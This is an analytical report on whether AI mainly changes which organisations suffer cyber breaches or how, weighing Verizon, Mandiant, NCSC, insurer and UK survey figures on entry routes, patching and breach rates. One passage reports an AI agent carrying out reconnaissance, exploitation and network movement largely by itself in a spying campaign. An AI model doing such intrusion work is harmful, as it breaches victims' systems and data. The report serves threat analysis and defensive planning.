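# Does AI mainly change which organisations get breached, or how they are breached?

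## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into the computer systems of companies, hospitals and public bodies. Security agencies mostly say that AI makes attacks faster and more numerous but changes the methods little. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who expects more incidents "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale.

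Many people also conclude that if the methods are old, so are the defences against them, and an organisation that already has those defences should be fairly safe. The extra harm from AI would then fall mainly on organisations that neglect basic security, so AI would change which organisations attackers breach but not how they breach them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the fullest academic version of this argument. It focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which patch slowly, understaff their security teams and run old software. Many of these have escaped attack so far because they were not worth an attacker's time, and Murphy and Stone expect cheap AI labour to make them worth attacking.

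Much practical advice depends on whether the claim is right. A forecaster who accepts it can spend less effort guessing the next attack technique and more on identifying who is exposed to current ones. A government that accepts it should direct its money to the least protected organisations. If the claim is wrong, both will have misdirected their resources, and the unexpected breaches will happen at organisations that had followed the official guidance.

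### How a breach unfolds

A breach is an incident in which an outsider gains confirmed access to an organisation's data or systems. It usually starts with a single foothold, and the entry route (the "initial access vector" in industry reports) is how the attacker gains it. Examples include an unpatched flaw in internet-facing software, a stolen password, and a phone call in which the attacker persuades an employee to reset an account. The first machine is seldom the one the attacker wants, so the next stage is movement inside the network, from machine to machine and from ordinary accounts to more powerful ones. Finally, the attacker copies valuable data, encrypts the victim's files and demands payment (ransomware), or does both.

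Different people can handle different stages of a breach. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes a market in which brokers package stolen credentials and sell them to ransomware groups, which then concentrate on moving through the victim's network and on extortion.

The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting agency, shows that one unpatched application can be enough for a large breach. In Murphy and Stone's account, the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it on 6 March. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, and staff patched their systems within days but missed one web application in an old part of the network. The attack began on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice the unusual traffic and shut the application down until 30 July. By then the intruders had taken records on about 148 million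 Americans.

Equifax's attackers used a known flaw, meaning one that is already public and usually has a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before any patch exists. The same flaw can move from one category to the other. WannaCry, self-spreading ransomware that hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, used a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about for years. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, so Murphy and Stone reasonably treat the episode as a failure to install it, although people often call it a zero-day attack.

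Published counts of breaches do not all use the same definition. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, counts an event as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party. This definition excludes attacks that only knock a website offline, but includes some events that involve no break-in, such as an employee leaving sensitive papers on a plane.

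### What basic security consists of

Basic security, or cyber hygiene, is a short list of well-known measures. The core ones are prompt patching, multi-factor login (which requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough), exposing few systems to the internet, and keeping tested backups. Patching and multi-factor login keep attackers out. Backups don't prevent breaches, but they reduce the damage by letting ransomware victims restore their files without paying.

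Official lists of recommended security measures vary a little. Verizon's includes visibility into one's own systems and suppliers, disciplined patching, practised response plans and a workplace culture that supports secure behaviour. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes a widely used set of security controls, matches measures to entry routes in its *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. To guard against the exploitation of software flaws, it recommends first making an inventory of all the software an organisation runs, then managing vulnerabilities continuously. Equifax had a patch and was willing to install it, but lacked a reliable list of the places where it had to be installed.

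An organisation is well protected if it has most of these measures and weakly protected if it lacks most of them, whatever its size. Equifax was large enough to have a security executive, a staffed IT department and regular audits, but one of those audits had found eight deficiencies in its patching years before the breach. A well protected organisation need not be "leading-edge", a term Murphy and Stone reserve for a small group of companies, such as the largest technology firms, that run their own security research. An ordinary manufacturer with prompt patching and multi-factor login is well protected.

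Weak protection is common. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The 32% figure may overstate how many businesses install updates that quickly, because some may not follow their policy.

### Three claims in one

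The view that AI mainly changes who the victims are combines three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. *Speed and scale.* AI lets attackers carry out known techniques faster, more cheaply and more often.
2. *Little novelty.* AI adds few techniques that attackers did not have before.
3. *Victims.* The extra breaches therefore fall mainly on weakly protected organisations.

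Few dispute AI's effect on the speed and scale of attacks. In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, NCSC judged that AI would raise the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". NCSC officials said again in November 2026 that the weaknesses under attack are not new, as Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

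Verizon has the best numbers on novelty. When attackers used AI to develop malware, a median of 55 known pieces of malware already used the technique involved. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports a similar finding from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions observed in those accounts fitted existing categories in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

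That perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to map onto the catalogue, and the catalogue's categories are broad. Verizon's 2.5% is stronger evidence, since it could easily have been higher. The two sources also overlap, because Anthropic contributed some of its results to Verizon's report. Verizon also warned that its assessment might already be obsolete given the pace of AI, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

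The real disagreement is over the claim about victims, which depends on the inference introduced by "therefore". Old techniques used at a new speed can hurt organisations that do the basics properly. Verizon warns, in the same Devdiscourse story, that AI is shrinking the time defenders have to deal with a known flaw from months to hours. A company that patches every serious flaw within a week is prompt by present standards but would still be open to attack for most of that week. Murphy and Stone concede this when they say that laggards who only catch up with today's best defenders will not have done enough.

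Lower costs are also ambiguous, because attackers could spend the savings on many more easy victims or on victims who used to be too much trouble. On the second possibility, Johnson writes that cheap AI tools leave attackers with no meaningful resource limits when they pick targets. Uplift is how much more attackers achieve with AI than the same attackers would without it, and the two possibilities correspond to two kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the factor by which AI raises the number of attempted attacks. Target uplift is the ability AI gives attackers to take on larger or better protected victims than before. There is plenty of evidence of volume uplift, but it does not establish how much target uplift there is.

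### Two meanings of "how"

The claim that AI does not change attack methods can mean either that attackers have no new techniques or that the route mix, the share of breaches that begin through each entry route, has stayed the same. The route mix can change a great deal even when attackers use only familiar techniques.

This has in fact happened. In Verizon's cases from November 2024 to October 2025, the exploitation of software flaws became the most common entry route, at 31% of breaches. The abuse of stolen credentials, which had led the year before, fell to 13%. Neither route is remotely new. Someone who asks whether attackers have invented anything will see continuity in these figures, and someone who has to divide a security budget between patching and password protection will see a large change. (Whether AI caused the change is a separate matter.)

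A shift among existing attack routes can also change which organisations get breached, without any new technique. A rise in attacks through unpatched flaws hurts organisations that patch slowly, but a rise in deceptive phone calls will reach even companies whose patching is flawless. The new victims therefore need not always be weakly protected.

One case could fit either meaning. Guru and colleagues describe a spying campaign, disrupted by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and movement inside networks largely by itself. The group behind it used 30 catalogued techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors in the study used at least as many, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out for the way the agent chained the steps together, which has no entry in ATT&CK. This kind of automation belongs under speed and scale because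 defenders already know how to block each step. Calling it a new method would weaken the little-novelty claim but would not change the question of who the victims are.

### Rates, shares and three outcomes

The breach rate is the fraction of organisations of a given kind that suffer a breach in a year. The victim share is the fraction of all breached organisations that are of a given kind. People often switch between the two measures, although they can change in quite different ways.

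Suppose half of 1,000 organisations are weakly protected and half are well protected. In an ordinary year, attackers breach 8% of the weakly protected organisations (40) and 2% of the well protected ones (10), so the weakly protected make up 80% of victims. If AI doubles both rates, to 16% and 4%, attackers breach 80 weakly protected organisations and 20 well protected ones. The weakly protected still make up 80% of victims, even though the risk has doubled for every organisation, including the well protected ones.

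Doubling both rates is one of three possible outcomes:

- **Concentration:** the weakly protected become a larger share of victims.
- **Proportional growth:** the shares stay the same.
- **Broadening:** the well protected become a larger share of victims.

The table shows one version of each. In all three, AI raises the total from 50 breaches to 100.

| | Weakly protected: rate (breaches) | Well protected: rate (breaches) | Weakly protected share of victims |
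|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8% (40) | 2% (10) | 80% |
| Concentration | 18% (90) | 2% (10) | 90% |
| Proportional growth | 16% (80) | 4% (20) | 80% |
| Broadening | 14% (70) | 6% (30) | 70% |

Weakly protected organisations suffer all 50 extra breaches under concentration, 40 under proportional growth and 30 under broadening. The claim that extra breaches fall "mainly" on them, read literally, is therefore true in all three rows and can't be used to distinguish between them. AI changes *which* organisations attackers breach, in the direction the claim predicts, only if the outcome is concentration. With the number of organisations in each group fixed, that happens only if the breach rate of the weakly protected grows by a larger factor than the other group's.

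For the same reason, finding that most victims of AI-assisted attacks had neglected basic security proves little. In the UK survey, about two thirds of businesses had no two-week patching policy, so about two thirds of victims chosen at random would lack one too. Shares of victims also don't measure damage, because they count a breach as large as Equifax's the same as a small one.

Official statements give some support to more than one outcome. In its 2025 assessment, NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable, which suggests concentration. It also expected AI to help skilled attackers find zero-days, and prompt patching does not protect against those. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier AI "changes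 the risk calculus for all organisations". That would fit proportional growth or broadening, but it does not rule out concentration.

Deciding between the outcomes requires several kinds of evidence, taken in order. Statistics on the causes of breaches come first, because they show which routes attackers use and which basic measures might have stopped them. These statistics cover only victims, so the next step is to find breach rates, which requires knowing how many organisations of each kind were not breached. The third step is to examine how attackers choose targets when attacks get cheaper. The claim can then be checked against the AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026, and the attacks that basic security does not stop show where it no longer holds. Together, this evidence makes it possible to calculate how far the mix of victims shifts, and to use the answer in forecasts and policy.

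## Reading the statistics on how breaches begin

Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of Verizon's cases and 32% of those in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. The figures are this close partly by luck, because the two companies drew on different victims, categorised breaches differently and saw different trends. Anyone using the figures to judge how many breaches basic security could have prevented needs to account for these differences first.

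### Where the cases come from

Verizon investigates some of its cases itself and gets the rest from contributors: large response firms, small forensics shops, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. This year it also put more effort into gathering cases in bulk from well-known extortion and spying campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. The resulting report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, more breaches than any earlier edition.

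A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Verizon calls its own a "sample of convenience", meaning that it uses the cases it can get. Its stated margin of error for breaches is at most 0.9 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. Publicised breaches are more likely to reach Verizon than secret ones. Ransomware, which appears in 48% of the breaches, may be over-represented because ransomware groups advertise their victims, which makes examples easy to find. Verizon warns that these groups also repost old breaches and make up new ones.

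Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations for the company's own clients in calendar year 2025. It covers what Mandiant calls "targeted attack activity", and only 13% of the cases involved ransomware. SecurityWeek noted that the statistics in the previous year's edition described Mandiant's clients, not attacks worldwide. It also quoted Mandiant as saying that it counts hours because one investigation can turn up three or four separate incidents. That is sensible, but it means readers can't work out how many cases each percentage is based on.

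### Cases without a known cause

Investigators can't always tell how an attacker got in. Mandiant leaves those cases out, so its 32% is a share of the investigations in which it could identify an entry route. The omitted cases probably differ from the rest. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, but intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor that spies plant on network equipment, went unnoticed for 393 days on average. By then, the record of how the attacker got in is usually gone. Mandiant's percentages are therefore likely to under-represent patient, skilled attackers and the breaches that basic security is least likely to stop.

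Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and excludes a record from any calculation that needs the unknown value, so the number of breaches counted varies from chart to chart. The chart of outside attackers by type covers 16,491 breaches, and the chart of specific targets within the victim organisation covers 9,723.

Verizon calculates its figures for entry routes from 19,905 breaches, which exclude those caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their access. Mistakes and misuse account for about 11% of all the breaches, so roughly 20,100 should remain. Since 19,905 is close to that number, almost every remaining case seems to have a known first step.

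That is suspiciously good, probably because Verizon records "the first initial action we can determine", which may not be the first thing the attacker did. The four routes it names add up to only 66%: exploited flaws 31%, phishing 16%, credential abuse (the use of stolen or guessed passwords) 13% and pretexting 6%. The other third includes less common routes and probably many cases in which the earliest evidence dates from after the break-in.

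### First step or any step

Credential abuse fell from 22% of breaches to 13% in a year, partly because Verizon added pretexting to the entry routes it tracks. In pretexting, the attacker deceives the victim in a live exchange, for instance by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a password, whereas a phisher sends a message and waits for someone to act on it. Such a call often ends with the attacker logging in as that employee, so the same breach can be classed as pretexting or credential abuse. Verizon says credential abuse would have been 16% without the new category, which means the change explains three of the nine percentage points.

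Verizon added the new category because several high-profile ransomware attacks had started with pretexting. It put pretexting's overall share at about the previous year's level, within statistical error, so the new category also doesn't show that pretexting is spreading.

The gap is larger between breaches that *begin* with a stolen password and breaches that involve one at any stage. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it, which suggests that attackers mostly use passwords to move around once they are inside. They mostly use software flaws to get in. Exploited flaws were the first step in 31% of breaches and appeared at any stage in 32%, though the two figures have slightly different bases.

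Both counts are correct, and they support different decisions. An organisation that wants to keep intruders out should worry more about flaws than passwords. One that wants to stop an attack at any stage has more chances to do so with multi-factor login than you would expect from the 13% figure.

### Why two honest samples differ

The table sets the two companies' figures side by side, with the previous year's in brackets where there is a comparable one.

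| | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 31% (20%) | 32% (33%) |
| Stolen credentials as first step | 13% (22%) | 9% (16%) |
| Phishing without live contact | 16% (16%) | 6% (14%) |
| Live deception, mostly by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Cases involving ransomware | 48% (44%) | 13% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the categories are defined. Mandiant counts email phishing and voice phishing, while Verizon's phishing category also includes text messages and its pretexting category also includes live email exchanges. Combining the categories for deception gives 22% of Verizon's cases and 17% of Mandiant's, a smaller gap than in either category alone. Mandiant also has a "prior compromise" category (10%) for intrusions in which one group breaks in and hands the access to another. Verizon would probably classify many of these breaches by how the first group got in.

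The share of breaches that begin with an exploit also varies by region, type of system and industry. In Mandiant's caseload, exploits began 51% of intrusions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa but 28% in the Americas. They began 6% of break-ins to cloud systems, where voice phishing was the most common starting point at 23%. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 20% of breaches in healthcare and 38% in manufacturing to exploited flaws, and warns that reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons. An overall figure averages across these groups, so it depends on how many cases from each are in the sample.

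Reweighting Mandiant's figures shows that the proportion of ransomware cases in the sample affects the figure for prior compromise much more than the figure for exploits. Among Mandiant's ransomware cases, exploits began 27% and prior compromise 30%. The overall figures were 32% and 10%, so the shares in its other cases must have been about 33% and 7%. If 48% of Mandiant's cases had involved ransomware, as in Verizon's sample, instead of 13%, the overall figure for exploits would fall from 32% to 30%, while the figure for prior compromise would rise from 10% to 18%.

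The trends are harder to reconcile. Verizon's share for exploited flaws rose by 11 points, while Mandiant's stayed flat, having already been 33% in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025). Verizon's bulk collection may be one reason. A single campaign against a widely used product can breach many organisations through the same flaw, so a company that starts collecting data on more of these campaigns will record more exploitation even if attackers' habits stay the same. Verizon does not say how much of the rise comes from this.

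Exploited flaws are the most common entry route in both Verizon's and Mandiant's samples. The share of cases starting with stolen credentials fell in both, by six percentage points in Verizon's (after allowing for the relabelling) and seven in Mandiant's. The big jump in exploitation appears only in Verizon's sample.

### What the patching figures measure

Verizon measured how quickly organisations fix flaws that attackers are known to have used, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Scanners at more than 13,000 organisations looked for the listed flaws, old and new. Organisations fully fixed 26% of those the scanners found, down from 38% a year earlier. They partly fixed 58% and left 16% untouched. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

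The patching figures come from organisations that scan their systems for flaws, not from the breach victims. Many organisations don't scan, so the figures probably make patching look better than it is on average. It would be a mistake to multiply them by the breach figures, for instance to argue that 74% of exploitation breaches must be due to unfinished patching.

"Fully fixed" is also a demanding standard, since a company with a listed flaw on a thousand machines has to patch all of them. Equifax, with its one missed application, would have counted as partly fixed. The results are much better when each affected machine is counted separately. Organisations had dealt with 65% of these cases by day 28, and about 9% looked likely to stay open indefinitely. The count by machine measures how much work staff completed, but the stricter standard is also useful because an attacker needs only one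 machine that they missed.

Organisations had more flaws to fix, and did not simply put in less effort. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11. In a separate set of more than a billion scanner records, the number of individual cases rose from about 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, although the number of organisations hardly changed. Defenders fixed 63.7 million of the 2025 cases before the flaw appeared in the catalogue, 30% more than the year before, but the share fixed that early fell from 17% to 12%.

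There also seems to be a limit to how quickly organisations can fix known flaws. In every year Verizon examined, between 60% and 70% of cases were still open a week after detection, and the organisation's maturity made little difference. So even well protected organisations are exposed to many known flaws during that first week.

### How many breaches basic security could have prevented

Mandiant's categories add up to 100%, so they are the easier ones to sort by whether basic security would have kept the attacker out.

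Stolen credentials go on the preventable side because multi-factor login defeats most attacks that use them, although *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes attackers who bypass the login by stealing the tokens that keep a user logged in. Voice phishing goes on the other side, because the attacker typically persuades the help desk to reset the multi-factor login that should have stopped the intrusion. Verizon says that defending against this takes rules tailored to each part of the business. Patching and multi-factor login also do little about dishonest insiders or a break-in at a supplier.

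Several categories leave it unclear whether basic security would have stopped the breach. "Prior compromise" doesn't show how the attacker first got in. "Web compromise" covers malicious advertisements and websites set up to infect visitors, which an up-to-date machine may or may not withstand. Phishing includes emails that ask for a password, where multi-factor login helps, and emails that carry malware, where it doesn't. "Other" combines password guessing, which basic security stops, with tampered software from a supplier, which it doesn't.

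Exploited flaws matter most and are the hardest to sort, since they include both known flaws and zero-days. The available figures count flaws, not breaches. According to a monthly review in Verizon's report, attackers used 29% of catalogued flaws in 2025 before public disclosure. Verizon also found that nearly half of the 991 listed flaws with recent activity were under attack almost every day, and 80% of these dated from before 2024. So most of the flaws that attackers use have had a patch for some time.

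That does not mean most *breaches* come from such flaws. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often, in server software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days when attackers began using them, but were later patched. Google's analysts saw at least four groups use the SAP flaw before the patch and six more afterwards. For the Microsoft flaw, they saw at least two groups before the patch and three more afterwards. So about 60% of the groups they saw exploiting these two flaws started using them when a patch was already available.

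A generous estimate is that 88% of exploitation is preventable, or 28 of Mandiant's 32 points. It counts the 71% of flaws that attackers first used after disclosure, plus 60% of the use of the remaining 29%. This is generous because some of these attacks came within days of the patch, before even a prompt organisation would have installed it. The low estimate simply assumes that zero-days and very recently patched flaws account for two thirds of exploitation breaches, which leaves 11 points as preventable.

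| Entry route (Mandiant) | Share | Preventable with basic security? | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 32% | Partly | 11% | 28% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | No | 0% | 0% |
| Prior compromise | 10% | Unclear | 0% | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Yes | 9% | 9% |
| Web compromise | 8% | Unclear | 0% | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% | Unclear | 0% | 6% |
| Insiders | 6% | No | 0% | 0% |
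| Third parties | 5% | No | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 13% | Unclear | 0% | 13% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **20%** | **74%** |

Basic security could have kept the attacker out in a fifth to three quarters of these cases. Neither figure is likely, because the low one assumes that basic security would have stopped none of the unclear cases and the high one assumes that it would have stopped all of them. Applying the same rules to Verizon's figures gives 23% and 90%. The 90% is so high because it includes the entire third of breaches with no named cause.

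The range would be narrower if investigators also published how each prior compromise began and the share of exploitation breaches in which a patch had been out for, say, a month. Until they do, a single figure for "preventable breaches" mostly reflects how its author handled the unclear cases.

Security companies publish much higher figures. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), "misconfigurations or lapses in security coverage materially enabled the intrusion" in more than 90% of incidents. This measure covers more than how attackers got in, because a lapse can help an attacker at any stage. The company's examples also go beyond basic security, including incomplete monitoring and overly broad access rights, and it sells products that close such gaps. Still, it is reasonable to look at every stage, and doing so suggests that the low total of 20% is too low,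 because some victims of voice phishing could have stopped the intruder at the next login.

None of these totals measures the share of victims that were weakly protected. An organisation can have most of the basic measures in place and still be breached through the one server it overlooked. That breach was preventable, but the organisation was well protected by the definition used here. The reverse also happens, when attackers use a zero-day against a company that rarely patches anything. So if 60% of breaches were preventable, the weakly protected share of victims could be higher or lower than 60%.

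### How much of the change is due to AI

In Verizon's 2026 DBIR, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, misreads this figure in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice whose headline attributes 31% of recent breaches to AI-assisted exploitation and cyberattacks. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), makes this mistake easy because it puts the 31% in the same sentence as "AI accelerating attacks from months to hours". Verizon adds in the body of the release that its data predate the latest frontier models.

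Breach investigations are poorly suited to measuring AI's role. Investigators reconstruct what an attacker did on the victim's network, and an exploit looks much the same there whether a person or a model wrote it. The figures can still show whether AI is needed to explain the change in how breaches begin.

AI doesn't seem to be the main influence on how breaches begin. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the growing inability to keep up with patching more than AI. Help Net Security notes, however, that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

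A rough calculation supports them. Exploitation rose from 20% to 31% of breaches while all other routes together fell from 80% to 69%, so exploitation grew about 1.8-fold relative to the rest. Over roughly the same time, the number of listed flaws still open after 28 days, counting each affected machine separately, rose 2.3-fold, from about 80 million to 184 million. If attackers had kept exploiting open flaws at the old rate, the larger backlog could have produced the whole shift without any contribution from AI. This does not prove that AI played no part, and Mandiant's flat trend suggests that some of the shift may not have happened at all.

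Phishing made up 44% of the ways of gaining entry for which attackers sought help from Anthropic's models, and exploiting flaws made up 32%, according to Verizon. The year before, Verizon had found that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled. Yet phishing began 16% of breaches in both years, and Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not be fooling more organisations. The evidence for that is weak, because the number of breaches that began with phishing could have risen even though their share did not.

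Mandiant says it does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Kutscher, who runs its consulting arm, traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". This is a credible judgement from people who saw the cases, but "direct result" is a strict test. If an attacker uses a chatbot to write a convincing message and a careless employee opens it, the breach counts as a human failure, even though AI may have made it more likely. Palo Alto Networks says attackers are still early in adopting AI, but that the impact is already visible. The two views are compatible, since AI helped some attackers in 2025 without noticeably changing how breaches began.

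Neither data set covers 2026. Verizon's cases stop in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December. Verizon wrote its passage on AI and the discovery of flaws in February 2026, but had to update it before publication in May because new models had done so well at finding flaws and writing exploits for them. Its figures are therefore best treated as a baseline from before the strongest models. On its usual schedule, Verizon's 2027 edition will cover November 2025 to October 2026, and will be the first in which those models could affect the share of breaches that begin in each way.

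## Comparing breach rates between kinds of organisation

Statistics on the causes of breaches cover only victims, so they can't show whether organisations that lack a security measure are at greater risk. That requires comparing victims with organisations that weren't breached.

### From victim shares to relative risk

Relative risk is the breach rate of organisations that lack a measure divided by the breach rate of those that have it. Two shares are enough to calculate it. Call the share of victims that lack the measure *v*, and the share of all organisations that lack it *q*. Then:

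relative risk = [v / (1 − v)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

Suppose B of N organisations suffer a breach. If a share q of the organisations lack the measure and have a share v of the breaches, their breach rate is vB/(qN). The rate for the others is (1 − v)B/((1 − q)N). Dividing one rate by the other cancels both B and N, so the comparison doesn't depend on how common breaches are overall.

If v and q are both 60%, the relative risk is 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1, so lacking the measure is associated with no extra risk. If v is 80% and q is still 60%, the relative risk is 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7. In the earlier example of 1,000 organisations, half were weakly protected and had 80% of the breaches. Their relative risk is therefore 4 ÷ 1 = 4, which matches the breach rates of 8% for these organisations and 2% for the rest.

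It is hard to find figures for breached and unbreached organisations that use the same definition of a security lapse and cover the same kind of organisation. Palo Alto Networks found lapses that helped the attacker in more than 90% of its incidents. If equally thorough investigators found such lapses in 80% of organisations without a breach, the relative risk would be about 2.3. If they found them in 90%, it would be 1. But hardly anyone searches an unbreached network as thoroughly as a breached one, so such comparisons tend to overstate the danger of the lapse.

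Good values of q are available for Britain. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covers 2,112 businesses, breached or not, interviewed between August and December 2025. About 47% used multi-factor login, and 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Only 24% had controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate covering firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and patching. The table shows what share of victims would have to lack each measure for a given relative risk.

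| What is missing | Share of all businesses (q) | Victim share if risk is equal | If risk is double | If risk is five times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | 53% | 53% | 69% | 85% |
| 14-day update policy | 66% | 66% | 80% | 91% |
| At least one of the five controls | 76% | 76% | 86% | 94% |

When most organisations lack a measure, small errors in counting the victims without it can greatly change the estimated risk. In the last row, organisations without the measure have twice the risk of those with it if they make up 86% of victims, and five times the risk if they make up 94%. Investigators who misjudge eight victims in a hundred could therefore more than double the estimate.

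### Breach rates by size

Few sources give breach rates by level of protection. Rates by organisation size are much easier to find, and many people use small size as a stand-in for weak protection.

Some of the best-known figures on size are counts of victims, not breach rates. Verizon lists 7,153 breaches at organisations with up to 1,000 employees, 466 at larger ones and 15,006 where the size is unknown. Small organisations make up 94% of the victims of known size, and about 96% of the ransomware victims. But Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) cites a US government estimate that 99.9% of American businesses are small. With v at 94% and q at 99.9%, the formula implies that a large organisation is about 65 times as likely as a small one to suffer a breach.

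The multiple of 65 is not a usable estimate, because the two definitions of "small" differ and Verizon's victims come from all over the world. The victims of unknown size are an even bigger problem, since the multiple would be 21 if they were all small and over 2,000 if they were all large. The cases of known size also look unusual, because Verizon attributes 100% of the small-business breaches to outsiders seeking money, although employees' mistakes and misuse account for about 11% of all the breaches it records. Verizon probably learns victims' sizes mainly from particular sources, such as records of ransomware attacks.

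Insurance data can mislead in the same way. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 98% of 10,402 claims came from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue, a group that includes nearly every company.

The UK survey avoids this problem because it includes businesses that had no breach. Cyentia, a research firm, compares publicly reported incidents with the number of companies in each revenue band. Insurers can divide claims by policies. Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries (Coalition, 2026), and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives Coalition's claims rates by policyholder size. Chubb, another large insurer, gives its rates by size separately for the United States and Europe in its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026).

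| Source and measure | Smallest group | Largest group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and Home Office: any attack noticed, including failed ones | 42% | 69% | 1.6 |
| DSIT and Home Office: cyber crime | 17% | 48% | 2.8 |
| Coalition: claims per 100 policies | 1.21 | 5.72 | 4.7 |
| Chubb, US: claims per 100 policies | 1.39 | 9.95 | 7.2 |
| Chubb, Europe and UK: claims per 100 policies | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.1 |
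| Cyentia Institute: modelled chance of an incident, relative to the median | 0.60 | 3.46 | 5.8 |
| Cyentia Institute: incidents relative to number of firms | 0.53 | 620 | about 1,170 |

Large organisations have the higher rate in every row, but the ratio of their rate to that of small organisations ranges from just above 1 to more than 1,000. Most of that spread comes from what each source counts and what it divides by.

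Cyentia gets two very different ratios from the same collection of incidents. The 620 makes sense as the largest companies' share of incidents divided by their share of all firms. Cyentia describes it as incidents per company, which can't be literally right, because twenty companies would then have more incidents than the roughly 12,000 a year in the whole public record. The modelled probabilities instead divide by the number of organisations already in the incident database, which leaves out every company that has never had a public incident. Most of those are small, so leaving them out raises the small firms' rate far more than the large firms'. The model also counts a company only once a year, however many incidents it has.

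According to Claims Journal (2020), Cyentia put the yearly chance of a breach in an earlier edition at about 50% for the 250 largest US firms and 2% for small and mid-sized ones, a ratio of 25.

The overall breach rate is also uncertain, though less so. For an ordinary organisation it is probably a few per cent a year. Coalition received 1.54 claims per 100 policies in 2025. In the UK survey, 19% of businesses were victims of cyber crime, but only 3% experienced any cyber crime other than phishing. Cyentia's model gives a typical firm a 9.3% chance of an incident in the next year, which Cyentia calls a deliberately cautious upper estimate.

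### Why large organisations have higher rates

Lawsuits explain much of the gap in the American insurance data. Chubb's small clients make claims about equally often in the US and Europe, but its large American clients make nearly six times as many claims as its large European ones. Chubb attributes the difference mostly to litigation, which is much rarer in Europe. Some of these claims don't involve a break-in. In one case, law firms threatened a company with thousands of legal claims over a tracking tool on its website, and the company settled for about $6.5 million.

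However, Europe's claims rates have only recently become almost equal across company sizes, and this may not last. In 2024, Chubb's large European clients had 2.7 times the claims rate of its small ones. Small firms' claims then rose by 86% in a year, while Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) put the rates for mid-sized and large companies at their lowest in years. Chubb's two reports define the European size bands differently, so the ratio of 1.1 is only approximate.

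Large organisations also notice more attacks. About 91% of large British businesses use security monitoring tools or monitor user activity, compared with 48% of all businesses. In micro businesses (those with fewer than ten employees), the owner or a senior manager usually answered the survey, and only 3% of respondents had a specific IT role. DSIT and the Home Office accept that the lower rates among small firms may partly reflect poorer detection and reporting. If micro businesses were only 35% as likely as large businesses to notice a cyber crime against them, the two groups' true rates would be about equal.

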